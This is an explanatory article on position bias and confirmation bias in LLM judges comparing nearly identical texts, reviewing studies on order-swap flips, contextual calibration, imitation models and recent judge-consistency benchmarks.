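# Position bias and confirmation bias in LLM judges that compare nearly identical texts

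## What are position bias and confirmation bias in an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess texts, usually the outputs of other language models. Often it reads two texts and names the better one. *Position bias* is a systematic tendency to favour the text in one position in the prompt, whatever the texts say. *Confirmation bias*, a term from human psychology, means seeking or weighing evidence so that it supports a view already held or suggested. The two come up together when a judge compares texts that barely differ. Swapping their order often changes the verdict, yet the judge gives reasons for its choice both times.

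Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also counted the judge's written explanation of its verdict as an advantage, but it is only an advantage if the explanation is related to why one text won.

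*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where E is the evaluation, x is the material being assessed, C is the surrounding prompt, ⊕ is the operation that joins x and C, and P is the model's probability distribution over what comes next. The formula is loose, but it makes clear that the model receives a single input, and the arrangement of that input can affect the verdict just as the words of the two texts can.

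Benchmarks are the most visible use of judges. In GDPval-AA v2.1, a test of 220 knowledge-work tasks, a panel of judges compares models' work in pairs, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings like those for chess players, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Developers also use judges to produce training data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge labels which of two responses is better, and the labels are used to train another model. Judges can also choose among drafts. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) have a model write eight solutions to a problem and run a knockout tournament among them, with LLM judges deciding each match.

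### Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring

In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two texts and picks the better one, or a tie if the prompt allows ties. If it doesn't, the comparison is a forced choice. Gu and colleagues also describe prompts with four options, which separate a tie between two good texts from a tie between two bad ones. In pointwise scoring, the judge is given one text at a time and scores it, say from 1 to 10, and whoever runs the evaluation compares the scores afterwards.

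Advocates of pairwise comparison argue that differences are easier to see side by side. Guan and Du compare it to an eye exam, where the optometrist shows patients two lenses and asks which is better, rather than asking what their prescription should be. Separate scores are also coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In 3,662 test pairs, the scores tied even though the reference standard ranked one response higher. When the same model compared those responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

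This readiness to pick a winner causes errors when neither response is better. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, as automatic checks confirmed, but one had a more assertive, wordier or more flattering tone. They told four open-weight models to judge only the formatting. When the models compared the two responses directly, they declared a tie on 2 to 7% of pairs, but when they scored each response separately, the scores matched on 85 to 93%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar mismatch with two small OpenAI models on 29 questions. The average gap between their scores for two competing answers was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, but both models still picked winners when comparing the answers directly.

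Order can affect pointwise scoring too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the criteria in a scoring rubric can change scores enough to change which response ranks first. But only pairwise comparison puts the two texts in different positions in the same prompt.

### The order swap

An order swap means showing the judge the same two texts a second time in the opposite order, in a separate call. Call the texts A and B. With ties allowed there are five possible outcomes, which Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, keep apart:

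| Outcome | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text twice | A (or B) | A (or B) | A preference that survives the swap |
| First slot twice | A | B | Order flip towards the first slot |
| Second slot twice | B | A | Order flip towards the second slot |
| Tie in one order | A winner in one order, a tie in the other | | The order decides whether there is a winner |
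| Tie in both orders | Tie | Tie | A consistent tie |

An order flip occurs when the judge picks the same slot in both orders and so prefers a different text each time. A decisive pair is one on which the judge names a winner in both orders. Zarei and colleagues point out that an order flip reveals an error without any human label. One of the two verdicts must be wrong if either text is better, and both are wrong if the texts are equally good.

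If a judge that used to flip on a pair now answers "tie" in only one of the two orders, its flip rate falls even though its verdict still depends on the order. Zarei and colleagues therefore also report total order disagreement, which adds these one-sided ties to the flips.

Lumping the outcomes together can also hide what kind of error a judge makes. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave several models 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist in different words. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both named a winner in at least 99% of calls, but their errors differed. Llama picked the same slot twice on 58 of the 60 pairs, so its false preference was almost entirely position bias. Qwen did so on 32 pairs and picked the same text twice on another 27, so a good part of its false preference had to do with the wording of the answers.

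### What chance alone produces

A judge that ignores the texts and picks a slot by tossing a fair coin has no position bias, but it still produces order flips. Under forced choice, its two calls on a pair, one in each order, can come out first-first, second-second, first-second or second-first, each with probability 1/4. First-first and second-second are order flips, so the judge flips on 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 of all pairs. If it also returns ties at random a third of the time, it flips on 2/9 of all pairs, which is still half of the pairs where neither call is a tie.

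A flip rate of 30% or even 50% does not by itself prove position bias. Suppose a judge picks text A with probability q in either order, and its two calls are independent. It flips with probability 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1/2. A flip rate clearly above 1/2 on decisive pairs therefore points to position bias. A lower rate could come from noise, or from a judge that decides most pairs on content and the rest purely by position.

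An imbalance between the two slots is better evidence of position bias. A judge that decided by coin toss would pick the first slot twice about as often as it picked the second slot twice. In one forced-choice setting of Zarei and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot twice on 52.25% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1%, a gap too large to come from random choice.

The first-shown rate measures this asymmetry as the share of non-tie verdicts that go to the text displayed first. Under forced choice it equals 1/2 + (F − S)/2, where F is the share of pairs with the first slot chosen twice and S the share with the second slot chosen twice. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this gives about 75.6%, against 50% for the coin. But a judge that picked the first slot in both orders on half of the pairs, and the second slot in both orders on the other half, would also have a first-shown rate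 of 50%, despite flipping on every pair. It therefore makes sense to report the first-shown rate and the flip rate together.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) adds a check called repetition stability, which measures whether the judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt again. If it does not, some of the order flips are probably random. Yagubyan reports an average "flip rate" of 13.6%, which is the share of repeated trials that differ from the majority verdict, not the rate of order flips.

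### The two biases

Zheng and colleagues illustrate position bias with two answers to an open-ended question, one from GPT-3.5 and one from the open model Vicuna-13B. GPT-4, the judge, rated the GPT-3.5 answer more detailed and superior when it came first, but favoured Vicuna's answer when the order was reversed. A judge can be biased towards either the first or the second answer, and the bias may be stronger on some pairs than on others. The definition of position bias doesn't involve the judge's reasoning, so a judge that outputs only a letter can also have it.

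Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for building a case, mostly unwittingly, for a conclusion already drawn. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) contrasts this with weighing the evidence on all sides, and with the deliberate case-building of attorneys. In a well-known task published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, participants are given the numbers 2-4-6 and asked to find the rule behind them. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess only with triplets that fit it, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", every such test gets a yes and the mistake stays hidden. Testing 3-5-7 would expose it, because that triplet also gets a yes but doesn't fit the guess.

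Two points from Nickerson's account also apply to LLM judges. First, people show confirmation bias even when they have no personal interest in the answer, so we need not assume that a biased model has a motive to favor one text. Second, evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. If a judge praises one summary as clear and concise when the other is equally clear and concise, the praise is accurate but gives no reason to prefer that summary.

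For a language model, the "view already held" in confirmation bias has to be something an experimenter can observe, such as the verdict the model gives before it writes any reasoning, or an opinion the experimenter puts in the prompt. The model shows confirmation bias if its reasoning favours that verdict or opinion by more than the texts warrant. This does not establish whether the model has beliefs.

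### Three kinds of close pair

The correct verdict on a close pair depends on the kind of pair. Exact copies are the simplest case. As Usami and colleagues note, only exact identity guarantees that there is no difference in content, so a tie is the only correct answer. Swapping the order is no use here because it produces an identical prompt. An experimenter can instead measure how often the judge picks a winner and which slot it picks.

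Texts of equal quality in different words are harder to use as tests because somebody has to establish that they are equally good. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses pairs that give the same substantive answer and differ only in citation-like presentation, and it treats a tie as the desired outcome. Usami and colleagues excluded natural-language pairs of this kind from their benchmark evidence because nobody had independently validated the equivalence. When a judge picks the same text in both orders, the cause may be a stylistic preference or a real difference that the researchers missed.

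Other pairs differ by a small edit, such as a corrected date, a missing step or a lost "not". One text may really be better, and a tie may mean the judge failed to notice. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* therefore counts ties as lost resolution when both answers are correct but one has moderately better support. A small edit can even leave a large quality gap (the difference in how good the texts are on the criterion in question). Guan and Du show two nearly parallel solutions to a competition problem about arranging seven numbers around a circle. One wrongly treats rotations as the same and arrives at 8, while the other reaches the correct answer, 56. A judge that flips on this pair has missed a plain error, which is a different failure from flipping on two equally good paraphrases, where the judge has invented a difference in quality.

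### A three-step explanation

Position bias and confirmation bias may act in sequence to make a judge reverse its verdict when two nearly identical texts are swapped. Position first makes the judge favour one text, and its reasoning then justifies that preference with trivial differences. Swapping the order would make the judge favour the other text, and so reverse the verdict. Each step needs its own evidence, because each could occur without the others.

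A first-shown rate well above or below 50% on close pairs would be evidence for the initial lean. Ideally, the rate would come from verdicts the model gives before writing any reasoning. A high flip rate would not be enough, for the reasons above.

The case-building is harder to establish. A judge that has to explain its verdict will write an explanation whatever decided the verdict, so finding reasons on both sides of a flip shows very little. The judge might produce the reasons after the choice, with no effect on it, or it might reach its verdict by weighing tiny differences even-handedly but noisily. Nickerson recounts a similar early objection to Wason's task. A participant who proposes 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "increasing by two" or to rule out "even numbers", and one can't tell which from the triplet alone. A better test would change which text the judge leans toward while holding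 the texts fixed, and check whether the reasons change with it. For instance, it would suggest case-building if the judge counted the same detail as a strength when its text came first and as a fault when its text came second.

The reversal is the easiest part to observe, since swapping the order measures it directly, but observing it cannot confirm the rest of the explanation. Zarei and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for their own order flips, which is that the judge uses position as a substitute for quality when the summaries are almost equally good and it cannot declare a tie. If they are right, position bias could produce the reversals without confirmation bias.

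## What did Zhao et al. (2021) and Gudibande et al. (2024) show?

Two earlier papers are relevant to parts of this explanation, although neither is about judges comparing nearly identical texts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed that the order of the examples in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers, and they proposed a correction. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed that human raters and GPT-4 can both rate a weak model highly once it has learned to write like a strong one.

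### Example order in GPT-3 prompts

Zhao and colleagues studied few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case for the model to complete. One of their prompts labels "Subpar acting" as negative and "Beautiful film" as positive, then gives "Amazing" and leaves the label blank. To classify "Amazing", they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) and the older GPT-2 on text classification, fact recall and extracting details from sentences.

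In one experiment, Zhao et al. (2021) took ten sets of four labelled film reviews and tried every possible order of each set. Reordering the same examples could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Order mattered even with only two examples. Accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came before the positive one, and 51.3% when the same two reviews were reversed.

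Accuracy remained unstable even with 16 examples in the prompt. Using a larger model helped on some tasks but not on others. With four examples, the standard deviation of accuracy on film reviews across different sets of examples was 10.2 points for the smallest GPT-3 model and 3.3 for the largest. On sorting news articles by topic, it was 8.3 points for the smallest and 10.9 for the largest.

### Majority-label, recency and common-token bias

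Zhao and colleagues attributed the instability to three biases. *Majority-label bias* is the model's tendency to give the most common answer among the examples. It also makes the model tend to repeat one of the example answers when they are all different. In a fact-recall task with four examples, 50.2% of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers repeated an example answer, when only 24.7% should have.

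*Recency bias* is the tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive example reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although the test set was balanced. In the fact-recall task, the model overused the answers from the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, from the third by 14.3 and from the fourth by 16.1.

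*Common-token bias* is a tendency to output words that were frequent in the model's training text, and it is unrelated to order. On a balanced set of encyclopedia-style entries in 14 categories, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The combined effect was usually a simple shift in the probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave "Positive" too high a probability for both positive and negative reviews, so many negative reviews ended up above the 50% threshold. But it still mostly gave positive reviews higher probabilities than negative ones. When the researchers raised the threshold to 68%, accuracy reached 94%, which shows that most of the errors came from a threshold that was too low.

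### Contextual calibration

Finding the right threshold normally requires labelled data, which few-shot users don't have. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by giving the model an input with no content. They kept the "Subpar acting" prompt but replaced the input "Amazing" with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

*Contextual calibration* divides each label's probability on the real input by its probability on the content-free input, then picks the label with the largest result. The paper's general correction is q = softmax(Wp + b), where p is the vector of original label probabilities. Contextual calibration sets b to zero and makes W a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_cf, where p_cf is each label's probability on the content-free input. The softmax doesn't change which label ranks first, so the predicted label is the one with the largest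 entry in Wp.

With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold. If p is the probability of "Positive" for a review and c is the content-free probability of "Positive", then p/c is larger than (1 − p)/(1 − c) exactly when p is larger than c. In the example, a review now counts as positive only if p is above 61.8%.

The researchers compare the procedure to zeroing a weighing scale. The procedure is "contextual" because each new set of examples, order or prompt format needs a new reading. In statistics, calibration usually means instead that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses the statistical sense when correcting LLM judges.

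The correction often raised accuracy a lot. On sorting news articles by topic with no examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9%. It made little difference where accuracy was already high, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-2 fell from 44.6% to 17.9% on a test of whether one passage implies another, again with no examples. The choice of content-free input also mattered. On film reviews with one example, the word "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while a string of random letters raised it to 79.3%. For their main results, the researchers averaged over three inputs, including an empty string.

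### The same idea applied to a judge

Zhao and colleagues did not apply contextual calibration to judging. The following example extends their idea, with invented numbers.

Suppose a judge makes forced choices between two texts, and we can read off the probability it gives to each slot. A natural counterpart to "N/A" is to put the same text in both slots, since then nothing in the content can favour either one. Say the judge gives the first slot 0.64 and the second 0.36. Now we show it a real pair, with text A first and text B second, and it gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. Taken at face value, A wins. The correction divides each figure by the one from the identical pair:

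- A: 0.60 / 0.64 ≈ 0.94
- B: 0.40 / 0.36 ≈ 1.11

Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives A about 0.46 and B about 0.54, so the verdict changes to B. The judge originally favored A, but by less than it favors the first slot when neither text is better.

This calculation assumes that position multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, here 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78. Swapping the order can test this. If the assumption holds, B should get about 0.68 when shown first. The judge would then have picked the first slot in both orders, an order flip, despite a slight underlying preference for B. If B got only 0.55 when shown first, the two calls together would favour A, and the correction would have moved the verdict in the wrong direction.

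Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) question the assumption in *CalibraEval*. They argue that a judge's bias and its underlying preference may combine in more complicated ways than multiplication, so they fit a more flexible correction. They also point out that a judge may favour a label, such as the letter "A", as well as a slot. If the first text always carries the label "A", the identical pair measures both preferences at once and can't separate them. A later method, *DIAL* (2026), builds display order into a statistical model of the comparisons.

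A judge may also detect that two texts are identical and respond differently than it would to two similar texts, which would make 0.64 the wrong baseline. If the prompt allows ties, there may be no baseline at all, because Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always returned a tie on two identical answers.

The adjustment is also sensitive to noise. Many users can't see a judge's probabilities and have to estimate them by repeating the call and counting verdicts. With 100 calls, the standard error on an estimate of 0.64 is about 0.05, larger than the 0.04 gap that changed the verdict here.

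### Training models to imitate ChatGPT

Gudibande et al. (2024) investigated whether small open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs had really caught up with ChatGPT. In early 2023, several groups had built such models and reported results close to ChatGPT's. The developers of one, Vicuna, rated it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande et al. trained imitation models from GPT-2 and from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA, using up to 150 million tokens of data. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT generate training data for a single task, such as 6,000 factual questions with answers.

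About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They saw each pair of outputs in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and could call them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority rating counted. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings of outputs for the same prompts showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. In both sets of ratings, adding imitation data made little difference, while using a larger base model helped.

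The benchmark results did not match. On exam questions, coding problems, school mathematics and factual questions, broad imitation left the models no better than before, or made them worse. The researchers' results for factual questions and news summaries show how much the type of training data mattered:

| Model | Factual questions (Natural Questions) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no imitation | 17 | 22.1 |
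| LLaMA 7B, broad imitation | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, narrow imitation | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, narrow imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Broad imitation improved ROUGE-1 but lowered the score for factual questions at both sizes. An earlier version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), has the same main results but leaves out the summaries and the school mathematics.

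### Why style can pass for quality

The imitation models became very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 classified 57% of LLaMA's outputs as authoritative in tone before imitation training and 98% afterwards. The lengths of the imitation models' answers also came to track ChatGPT's.

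One example in Gudibande et al. (2024) compares ChatGPT's and an imitation model's answers to a question about two machine learning algorithms. Both answers open with an overview, list differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the researchers call the imitation model's completely inaccurate.

A rater can see the tone and layout of an answer at a glance, but checking its facts takes time and knowledge of the subject. In most answers people read, a clear structure and a confident tone probably do go with knowledge of the subject, so it is reasonable to rely on them when checking is difficult. Imitation training breaks that link, because a model can learn the style from a modest amount of data without learning the facts. Gudibande and colleagues give much the same explanation, and say that crowd workers without expertise or much time may miss the errors.

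This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate it. The crowd workers rated open-ended answers, while the benchmarks used different questions that tested facts, code and mathematics. Some of the 70% could come from prompts, such as requests for brainstorming, on which the imitation model's answer really was as good. A cleaner test holds the relevant content fixed and varies only the tone, as Tripathi and colleagues later did with their formatting pairs. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) also found that LLM judges favour long answers and an authoritative tone, and that direct comparison makes this worse. Both studies tested LLM judges, so they support the explanation more directly for GPT-4's ratings than for the crowd workers'.

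### From these papers to judges of close pairs

Zhao et al. reordered solved examples in a prompt that then asked about a single new input, whereas an order swap reorders the texts that the judge is comparing. Their results would apply most directly to a judge whose prompt includes sample comparisons with their verdicts. If the last few samples all ended in "A", recency bias would be expected to pull the judge towards "A" on the next pair. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), which is about LLM judges, cites Zhao et al. only for what they measured, the effect of example order on GPT-3's accuracy.

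Recency bias should not be assumed to apply to judges comparing two texts. It would make them prefer the second text, but most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested favoured the first, and Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first-shown response on 21 of 29 questions. The idea of a shifted threshold does apply by analogy. A modest shift changes only the answers that were already close to the threshold, and two nearly identical texts ought to produce such answers. This is an inference about judges, since Zhao and colleagues didn't vary how similar any two texts were. Their experiments also provide no evidence about whether a judge builds a case for its first choice, because GPT-3 gave its label without writing any reasoning.

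Confirmation bias has an even weaker connection to the work of Gudibande and colleagues, who never use the term or test for it. Their closest remark is that GPT-4's agreement with the crowd workers suggests LLMs may replicate "some human-like cognitive biases", which they leave to future work. A test would require giving the raters an initial opinion or recording one, and they did neither. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) does give judges an initial opinion, using a false hint.

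Their pairs also differed from nearly identical texts. The two answers could look alike while one was full of errors, so raters sometimes missed a large gap in quality. A preference for confident writing doesn't explain why a judge's choice changes when the answers are swapped, because the same answer is the more confident one in either order.

GPT-4's ratings in Gudibande et al. (2024) may still have had some position bias. Gudibande and colleagues randomised the order for the crowd workers, but they describe no order swap for GPT-4, for which they followed the procedure that Vicuna's developers had used. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested that procedure on 80 questions. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answers with ChatGPT's, Vicuna won 51.3% of the time if its answer came first and 23.8% if it came second. Vicuna is itself an imitation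 model, so this is close to the comparison that Gudibande and colleagues made, and the exact level of GPT-4's preference for ChatGPT in their study is hard to trust. Position bias in GPT-4 doesn't affect the mismatch they found between the crowd ratings and the benchmarks, because that result doesn't depend on GPT-4.

Neither paper showed a judge two versions of the same text in both orders. *Tampered ML* (2026) compared pieces of machine learning research with copies containing a planted flaw, in both orders, and found that models often picked the original in one order but not the other.

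## How often do judges contradict themselves on identical or nearly identical texts?

When two texts are exact copies and the prompt allows a tie, LLM judges almost always call it a tie. When the texts differ even slightly, many judges pick a winner, and swapping the order reverses many of their verdicts. The flip rate is between 20% and 70% in most of the studies below, but one judge flipped on nearly every pair and a few never flipped.

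### Exact copies

Usami and colleagues call a preference between two exact copies "dark current", after the current that flows through a light sensor in complete darkness. Their main test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that pairs better answers with worse ones, and put the same good answer in both slots. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B compared the copies under a neutral prompt and under a stricter one that told them to treat small differences in wording as a tie. Both judges called a tie on all 102 questions under both prompts.

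Finding no false winners doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A judge that named a false winner 2.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of calling all 102 comparisons ties, so rates above roughly 3% are unlikely. The researchers again found no false winners with another 485 questions and a third judge, Qwen3.5-35B, which lowers that limit to about 0.6%. When they ran the original 102 questions on two more judges, the only false winners were two that gpt-oss-120b picked under the neutral prompt. It chose the first slot both times, which would happen a quarter of the time if it picked slots at random.

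Tests on identical answers in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a tie in all 1,200 comparisons, and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in all 400. GPT-5.5, the paper's third commercial judge, was not tested this way.

When Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two copies of an ordinary text, it declared a tie on all 40 calls, but it named a winner on all 40 calls with two empty texts and on all 40 with two texts made of spaces. Pooling the three groups gives a false preference rate of 67%, which would wrongly suggest that the model invents differences between ordinary copies. Each blank group repeated a single prompt 40 times, so it amounts to little more than one observation. Rejecting blank outputs before judging avoids the problem.

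Ties on exact copies are weak evidence of how a judge will treat two texts that are merely close, although a failure to tie on them is a bad sign. Llama-3.1-8B tied on every ordinary copy but followed position on nearly all of the 60 reworded pairs that Usami and colleagues gave it. The same caution applies to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, which roughly infers from ties on exact copies that a judge has no general position bias, and so attributes the order effects on the paper's other pairs to the citations that only one of the two texts carries.

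### The same content in different words

The 60 reworded pairs came from ten tasks, each with a checklist of five required elements. Usami and colleagues built answers that covered the first element, the first two, and so on up to all five. Each pair consisted of two answers that covered the same elements in different words, so they were equal in quality on the checklist, and their lengths differed by at most five words. Three judges compared every pair in both orders, and a tie was allowed.

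| Judge | Calls that named a winner | Same text twice | Same slot twice | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

A pair with a winner in both orders counts as two calls that named a winner, and a pair with a winner in only one order counts as one. Qwen2.5-32B named a winner in both orders for 5 of the 60 pairs and in only one order for 21, so it named a winner in 31 of 120 calls, or 25.8%.

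By that measure, Qwen2.5-32B looks about four times better than the other two judges. But its verdict still changed with the order on 26 of the 60 pairs (43%), mostly between a winner and a tie. It never picked the same text in both orders, so its verdicts show no sign of a preference for particular wording.

A stricter prompt removed all of Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences on these pairs, but it also made the judge miss real differences. When one answer covered one more required element than the other, the judge found the better answer 94% of the time under the original prompt and only 50% of the time under the strict one. The misses became ties, as one would expect if the prompt raised the difference the judge required before naming a winner without making it better at detecting differences. Having no false preferences doesn't by itself show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that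 always answered "tie" would have none either.

The same trade-off appeared when Usami and colleagues gave this judge 102 pairs of benchmark answers of similar length, with one answer in each pair labelled better by the benchmark. They tested each pair in both orders, for 204 calls per prompt. Compared with the neutral prompt, the strict prompt raised the number of ties from 1 to 67 and cut wrong choices from 35 to 16, but it also cut correct choices from 168 to 120. Accuracy under the strict prompt still depended on display order, at 46% in one order and 72% in the other, compared with 87% and 78% under the neutral prompt. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt increased both ties and wrong choices, so strictness doesn't reliably improve accuracy even when the judge picks a winner.

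### Two answers from the same model

In the oldest test of this kind, from 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in their MT-Bench benchmark twice. They sampled with some randomness, so the two answers were similar but not identical. Neither answer should be better on average, although one may be better on a given question. They note that even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

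Three judges then compared the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results on 65.0% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When the judges were inconsistent, they nearly always favoured the first answer. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of questions and the second on none, while GPT-4 favoured the first on 30.0% and the second on 5.0%.

When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was mostly towards the second answer, which it favored on 28.7% of questions, against 11.2% for the first. They concluded that Claude-v1 had favored the name "Assistant A" itself. GPT-4's results hardly changed. With only 80 questions, GPT-4's 65% consistency has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but sampling error could not plausibly account for all of these judges' inconsistency.

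### Lightly edited stories

All three of those judges are long out of date, but newer judges still have the problem. In April 2026, Lech Mazur (LechMazur, 2026) launched a benchmark to measure it. He had noticed GPT-5.4 favouring the first text in his own everyday comparisons, and he wanted to shame AI companies into fixing this. For each item, the judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story twice, with the order swapped the second time, and can decline to pick a winner.

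His worked example compares two versions, X and Y, of a text about a midnight bakery. GPT-5.4, at its high setting, answered "1" when X came first, choosing X, and "1" again when Y came first, choosing Y. Its choice changed with the order, so the pair counts as an order flip. If the model had declined to choose in either order, the pair would have been left out of the flip rate altogether.

When the benchmark launched, the median model flipped on 45% of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. By June 2026 the benchmark had 193 story pairs and results for 36 models. Flip rates then averaged 43.0% and ranged from 19.8% to 72.5% across models. The average first-shown rate was 64.3%.

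An average flip rate of 43% is below the coin-tossing level, so the evidence for position bias has to come from the first-shown rate. Let F and S again be the shares of pairs with the first slot and the second slot chosen twice, here counting only decisive pairs. Strictly, the earlier formula then needs a first-shown rate from decisive pairs too, but the published average should be close to that. This gives:

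- F + S = 0.430
- F − S = 2 × (0.643 − 0.5) = 0.286
- F ≈ 0.358 and S ≈ 0.072

An average judge picked whichever story came first both times on about 36% of decisive pairs, whichever came second both times on about 7%, and the same story both times on the remaining 57%. These averages probably understate how much position matters, because models that lean towards the second slot, as Mistral Large 3 did in the April results, partly cancel out those that lean towards the first. The models with flip rates of 66% and 72.5% also flipped clearly more often than they would have by tossing a coin.

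Position affected scores as well as choices. The judges rated the stories from 1 to 7, and a story scored 0.26 points higher on average when it came first. This suggests that the judges weren't only using position to break ties. But a model that has just picked a winner may adjust its ratings to match, so the ratings aren't independent evidence of how it evaluated the stories.

Low flip rates in this benchmark can mislead because they count only decisive pairs. In April, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, flipping on 20% of its decisive pairs, but only 55% of its pairs were decisive. Over all pairs, it named the same winner twice on about 44%, flipped on 11% and left 45% unresolved. Some of those unresolved pairs may be one-sided ties, which the flip rate leaves out. LechMazur considered ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the cleanest performers because they combined low flip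 rates with solid coverage.

The benchmark tests many judges, but on a narrow range of texts. Most are fiction, and a single pair of models made the edits. A judge that liked one editor's style would look consistent here and might flip much more on edits by other models. A judge also can't check a story for correctness, as it could a proof or a summary of an article. Nobody had tested longer stories when the benchmark came out. LechMazur thought that people look less order-biased than these judges, but he cited research on the order of options in survey questions, which is a different task. A direct comparison would require people to judge these same stories in both orders.

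### Summaries of the same article

Zarei and colleagues had four models each summarise the same 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, published between July and October 2025, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. The researchers therefore had the models redraft their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, which was one tenth of the article's length. The longer summary then won about 57% of decided pairs.

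With length mostly controlled for, the judges flipped on about 36% of pairs overall when they had to choose a winner. Placing the article before or after the two summaries changed the flip rate of three judges considerably.

| Judge | Flips, article first | Flips, summaries first | Disagreement between identical calls, summaries first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% | 12.8% |
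| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The last column gives a useful baseline. The researchers sent identical prompts three times for a subset of 50 articles and counted how often two calls gave different verdicts. If order had no effect, an order swap would be just another repeat, and the flip rate would be about the same as this disagreement rate. For GPT-4o-mini it is nearly thirty times as high, so almost none of that judge's flips can be noise. For GPT-OSS-120b, more than half of the flips could be. (The repeat calls to DeepSeek-V3.1 went to a different deployment of the model, so its figure is a rougher guide.)

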